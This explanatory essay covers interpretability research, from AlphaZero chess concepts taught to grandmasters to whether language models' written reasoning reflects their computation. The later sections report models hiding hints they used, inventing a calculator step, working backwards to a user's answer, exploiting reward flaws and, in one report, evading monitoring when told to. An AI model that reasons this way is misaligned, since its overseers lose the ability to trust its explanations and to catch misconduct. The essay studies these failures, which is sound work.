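|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| After move 2 | (5, 4) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |

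The direction (0, 1) fails because it gives the preferred line a lower score after move 1. The direction (1, 1), of size 2, works, with score differences of 1 and 3. The direction (0.5, 0) also works, with differences of 1 and 1, and has a size of only 0.5. This is the solution, because a positive weight on the second unit would make the first condition harder to meet, and a negative weight would make the second condition harder to meet. The candidate concept is therefore whatever makes the first unit more active.

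Schut and colleagues used layers with up to 16,384 numbers. That allows so many directions that one of them could easily fit a few lines of play by chance. They also added worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which rules out more directions, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. The researchers looked for other positions in which the same direction satisfies the same inequalities, and used these as puzzles. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on others. For comparison, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much good examples would help even if they weren't chosen for the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6%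 of the candidates.

In the published examples, students learned a concept faster from its own puzzles than from random positions. Students trained on these puzzles also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. They therefore learned something more general from the puzzles, as well as the intended concept.

The second filter tests whether the concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then measured how well each set of directions could reproduce the concept:

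novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the β's and γ's are the multipliers that bring each sum closest to v. Suppose v is (3, 4), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The human direction matches the 3 but misses the 4, for a squared error of 16. The AlphaZero direction matches the 4 but misses the 3, for a squared error of 9. The novelty score is the difference, 7, which is positive because the concept fits AlphaZero's games better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

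A positive score doesn't prove that people lack the concept, because grandmasters may understand an idea that seldom comes up in their games. The two sets of games also differ only moderately by this kind of measure. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

### The test on four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved about four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

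| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would match a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move is not wasted, because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. Later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, with no immediate compensation for the difference. After this sacrifice,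 White stands better if Black's pawn has advanced but has a lost position otherwise.

The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle for the same concept, the player gave ordinary reasons for AlphaZero's first move, such as protecting a square, but called a later pawn sacrifice "not natural". The grandmasters described other ideas as "clever", "something new" and "very complicated".

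### How much the players learned

All four players improved, but four is a small sample. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, and whole-number changes that add up to 11 across eight rises, three ties and two falls give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than seven would be.

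The more serious problem is that there was no control group. Nobody took both tests without the lesson, or with a lesson on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games instead. If grandmasters in such a group had gone from 25% to 40%, only 7 of the 22 points could be credited to the concepts.

Practice could plausibly have this effect, because a player who has just seen a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoids the natural move has good reason to distrust their own first idea in the next puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. Puzzles for one concept also improved the student networks' play in unrelated positions, which gives some reason for doubt. A final test that included puzzles for concepts a player had not studied would have shown whether the players had learned particular concepts or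 only AlphaZero's general style.

A correct answer also doesn't show why the player chose it. The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or what the puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but they concede that this description may be incomplete. They also compared the concept's direction with those of named concepts and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which relate the concept to familiar ideas but don't define it.

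*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test of whether a person has learned a superhuman chess concept. The person predicts whether the concept is present in new positions, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's. If they can't compute the right answers, they can measure whether the person's Elo rating improves. The first test would have suited this study because the researchers could use a concept's direction to score any line of play.

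### Explaining an idea that people don't have

The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warned that people would struggle to understand faithful explanations of a network whose representations did not resemble human concepts. AlphaZero's representations partly resemble them. "It weakens the king's shelter" is an accurate explanation of the bishop move, and any chess player can understand it. But it leaves out why this weakness justifies giving up a queen when many similar weaknesses would not, and a fuller explanation would have to teach the player that reason.

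There may be nothing more to teach. Schut and colleagues admit that the individual elements of the plan are familiar, and a move can be right simply because the search looked further ahead than a person can. In that case, the accurate explanation is a long list of variations. The grandmasters' success on new puzzles counts against this, because calculations from one position don't transfer to another. With a control group, that success would be much better evidence that they had learned a concept.

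Teaching also demands a lot from the learner. These players had spent their lives studying chess, and they still missed more than half of the puzzles afterwards. CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, could not reasonably be expected to study dozens of credit files until she could sense which applicants the model classifies as bad risks.

Later studies have extended this work to other chess networks. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network design that made Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, stronger by more than 100 Elo points. The study found features for familiar concepts such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and for "lesser-known patterns". In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three players, one rated a little above 1000, scored how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of position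 and how complex it seemed. These scores can show that people recognise a pattern, but not that they can use it to find better moves.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cautions that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays without search at an Elo of 2750 but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That network may depend heavily on familiar patterns, and what look like general concepts in it might not hold in Chess960. This doesn't show that AlphaZero has the same weakness, but testing its concepts on shuffled positions would be a useful check.

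Earlier work found that Leela's network computes some future moves internally, without a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences acquired in training can override the results of this look-ahead. If that is right, an explanation could describe the look-ahead accurately and still give the wrong reason for a move.

Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson and see its replies. In the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster could have played the natural move, continued to the queen sacrifice and seen that the sacrifice fails when Black's pawn is still on its starting square. This would give the player a counterfactual explanation to test on the board, even without a name for the idea.

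## Language models that explain their own reasoning

AlphaZero can't describe its chess concepts in words, so researchers had to infer them from its activations. A language model can write a paragraph about how it reached an answer. Anyone can read that paragraph, while a saliency map or a list of Shapley values takes some training to interpret. But the paragraph may not accurately describe what the network computed.

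A language model is a deep network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing. To make a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out steps before its final answer and training reinforces steps that tend to lead to highly rewarded answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy.

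The reasoning steps a language model writes out, known as a chain of thought, are part of the calculation because the network reads them as it produces the next token. But they record very little of the work behind each token. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* retells a thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, in which a woman is solving a problem at a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds and can leave herself only one word each time. The words help her reach the solution, but none of them records the ten seconds of thought that led to it.

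### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They can't compare the reasoning with the full computation, because nobody has a complete account of what a large network computed. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which TecnoAndroid describes, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always A, and this pattern influenced the models' later answers. A model might then name Sydney as Australia's capital because it is option A, but justify the choice by the city's fame. Young (2026) writes in *Lie to Me* that such features systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

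In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. They then counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the answer.

| Effect of adding the hint | Cases | Reasoning mentions the hint |
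|---|---|---|
| Same answer as before | 55 | Not counted |
| New answer, but not the hinted one | 5 | Not counted |
| Switch to the hinted answer | 40 | 10 |

The faithfulness rate is 10 / 40, or 25%. Dividing by all 100 cases would penalise the model for not mentioning hints that had no effect. The rate can still be too low, because a model may switch answers by chance when it gets the same question twice. If 8 of the 40 switches would have happened anyway, and none of those 8 texts mentions the hint, the rate among the 32 switches the hint caused is 10 / 32, or 31%.

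According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign that the reasoning was faithful.

Further reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the models mentioned the hints modestly more often, but the improvement then levelled off. In another experiment, they rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications for these answers. According to Young, less than 2% of the texts in this kind of training mentioned the hint, so a developer reading the models' plausible arguments would rarely have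 seen that they had used a shortcut.

Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a worded hint changed the model's answer. The table shows faithfulness rates for six of the models, using two ways of scoring the same texts.

| Model | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Scored by word search and three other models |
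|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 scores their reasoning and first when a word search does. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the word search accepted any text with a telltale phrase such as "the professor believes". A text can mention a professor's opinion without disclosing that it decided the answer. For hints of that kind, the average faithfulness rate was 53.9% by Claude's judgment and 97.3% by the word search, so readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret a faithfulness rate.

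The scores also don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a looser standard for what counted as mentioning a hint, and that the model itself may have changed.

A model's rate also does not measure how easily hints sway it. MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 have similar rates, but hints changed 20% of MiniMax's answers and 41% of DeepSeek's. Out of 100 questions with hints, MiniMax would therefore give about 5 answers because of a hint it didn't mention, and DeepSeek about 10.

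Many people read only the final answer. Using a rougher word search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may simply have left out the hint because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it.

Zaman and Srivastava raised a different objection to hint tests in July 2026. As Exame reports, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the steps never mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A failed test therefore means that the explanation leaves out an influence, but the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

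Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes a test with ordinary questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently for each answer. The likely cause is a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the arguments don't mention. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for some models on the market, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are consistent with the hint results, because the hint tests count only cases in which the hint had influenced the answer.

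### More features than neurons

A hint test can't show how the network reached its answer if it didn't use the reasoning it wrote. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to trace the computation itself. They could not read it from individual neurons, the network's units, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. A feature here is a pattern of activity that corresponds to one concept, much like the concept directions in AlphaZero. In this invented example, two neurons represent three features.

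| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 |
| Court cases | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Neuron 1 is active for both French and court cases, so it has no single meaning. If both neurons have an activation of 2, the network could be representing both French and arithmetic, each at strength 2, or court cases alone at strength 2.8.

A sparse dictionary settles such cases by assuming that few features are active at once. It is a second network, which learns a long list of features and tries to rebuild the first network's activity from as few of them as possible. In simplified form, its training minimises

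(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

where λ sets how strongly to favour short descriptions. Both descriptions above rebuild the activity exactly. French and arithmetic have a total activity of 4 and court cases only 2.8, so the dictionary chooses court cases. If the text was really a French arithmetic book, the dictionary would be wrong.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced part of the network with these features and called the result a replacement model. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, then removed the minor contributions to produce a diagram of the main steps. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original network, so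 they tested it by suppressing features in the original and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram contained a step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network follows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other takes only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum must end in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

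Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no such procedure in the network. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them by a separate method that no text describes.

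The model had already given its one-word answer, 95, so the explanation was post hoc. If it had written out the carrying first, the network would have processed those steps before producing the answer and could have used them in the calculation.

Reasoning that comes before the answer can be unfaithful too. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples:

- **Faithful.** The model needed the square root of 0.64. The diagram showed it using the square root of 64, as its text indicated.
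- **Made up.** The model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. Its text claimed that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation.
- **Worked backwards.** The model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The network divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

The true cosine is about 0.76, so the third text gives a false intermediate result that leads to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root example, the model reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested. A reader who saw only one text from each case would have had trouble telling the two cases apart. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) warns that such faked reasoning can be very convincing.

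### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words.

The replacement model also differs from the original. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer network, the replacement model with the largest dictionary matched the original's most likely next token in only 50% of cases, though the researchers had left out easy predictions, which would have raised the figure. For a single prompt, they can add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction, and the two models may still use different mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain attention,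 the part of the network that decides which earlier tokens to draw information from, so Lindsey and colleagues could show the model working backwards from the user's answer but not why it had used that answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) examines which parts of a model's computation the model could put into words. Its method calculates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance of each token now or later in the text. This is a gradient, as in the simplest saliency maps, but averaged over 1,000 prompts. For any activation, the method lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write at some point.

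When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. The list of words for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and words such as "thoughts". When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

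The paper concludes that models can report on a small set of representations but not on the much larger amount of processing around it. If that is right, even a model trained to explain itself as fully as possible would leave out most of its computation. The two paths in the addition example may be part of what the model can't report. But the method is approximate. It misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and the lists it produces for the first third of the network are mostly unreadable.

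### Why some reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that written reasoning is useful despite these gaps. While a standard language model produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down. If a network can do 10 successive steps per token and a task needs 35, it must write down at least three intermediate results, after steps 10, 20 and 30.

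For hard tasks, the text must contain some of the reasoning, and people can usually understand it because the model learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit a flaw in their reward often openly write that they are doing so. They add that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning that a model had to write from reasoning it only tended to write. A model can copy a hinted answer without a long calculation, so it can easily leave the hint out of its text, but a plan with dozens of steps would be harder to leave out entirely.

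If a model's written explanation reveals a bad reason, that is good grounds for an investigation. But a harmless-looking explanation is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the reasoning that mattered may have taken place in the model's activations.

They also warn that training can make the written reasoning less faithful. Suppose the correct answer to a problem has leaked into the prompt. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a model that ignores the leak is right 60% of the time. An automated grader reads the reasoning and takes off 5 points if the reasoning mentions the leak.

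| Behaviour | Grader sees only the answer | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the leak and mentions it | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the leak without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |
| Works out the answer | 6 | 6 |

The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it makes cheating without mentioning it the best policy. If the grader sees only the answer, training favours neither mentioning the leak nor leaving it out, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers alone did little to improve faithfulness.

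OpenAI normally hides a model's reasoning from automated graders during training, but it has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did no damage and mostly agrees with the analysis.

### Less readable reasoning in 2026

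OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. Reasoning can leave out a lot and still make misconduct easy to predict. In that earlier study, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A small model with long reasoning could match a larger one with short reasoning and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing.

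OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and in some tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it succeeded. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, so less readable reasoning doesn't by itself mean worse behaviour. But it leaves outsiders with less evidence for checking OpenAI's claim about restrictions.

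The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety report, which found lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less. A later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, which the Russian business magazine Инк summarises, attributes the trend to the models' greater ability, network design, training methods and efforts to save computing.

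Astra has a looped design, so activations can pass through the same layers several times before the network writes a token. If the network in the example above looped three times, it could do 30 steps per token and would need to write only one intermediate result instead of three. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests, which other developers could use to report comparable results.

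### Relying on the text in medicine and law

Lindsey and colleagues also traced medical examples. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache and a blood pressure of 162/98. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested visual disturbances and then wrote that the case pointed strongly to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This explanation seems to have been faithful. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a bile disorder, the other diagnosis the network had represented.

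Another patient, a 45-year-old man, had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, listed his symptoms and explained that chest pain could indicate acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Features for that condition contributed to the answer, but his listed symptoms affected those features at most weakly. A doctor would still find this rationale as orderly as the one for preeclampsia.

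These are a few textbook cases, and no doctors took part, so they don't show how often such texts mislead people. Lindsey and colleagues still caution that relying on written reasoning in medicine may not be acceptable, because it often misrepresents what the model computed. Written reasoning also tends to be persuasive. Fluent explanations of charts and heat maps have raised people's trust in predictions, but no one tested whether that trust was deserved.

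Some evidence suggests that written reasoning can mislead another model. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, and two models from the same family may miss the same problems. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

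A lawyer would have a similar difficulty if a lender used a language model to refuse CK her phone contract. The model could easily write a concise explanation in plain language, which is part of what the CJEU requires. But the explanation must also describe the procedure the lender actually applied, and the lawyer couldn't tell from the text alone whether it did.

The lawyer could ask an authority to test the explanation the way researchers test hints. The authority would change only CK's address and run the model again several times, in case the answer varies by chance. If the decision usually changed but the reasoning never mentioned her address, the explanation would have left out a fact that decided her case. A hospital could do the same with a patient's age or insurance. This test requires access to the model, and someone has to suspect the right fact, because the explanation doesn't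 show what it omits.
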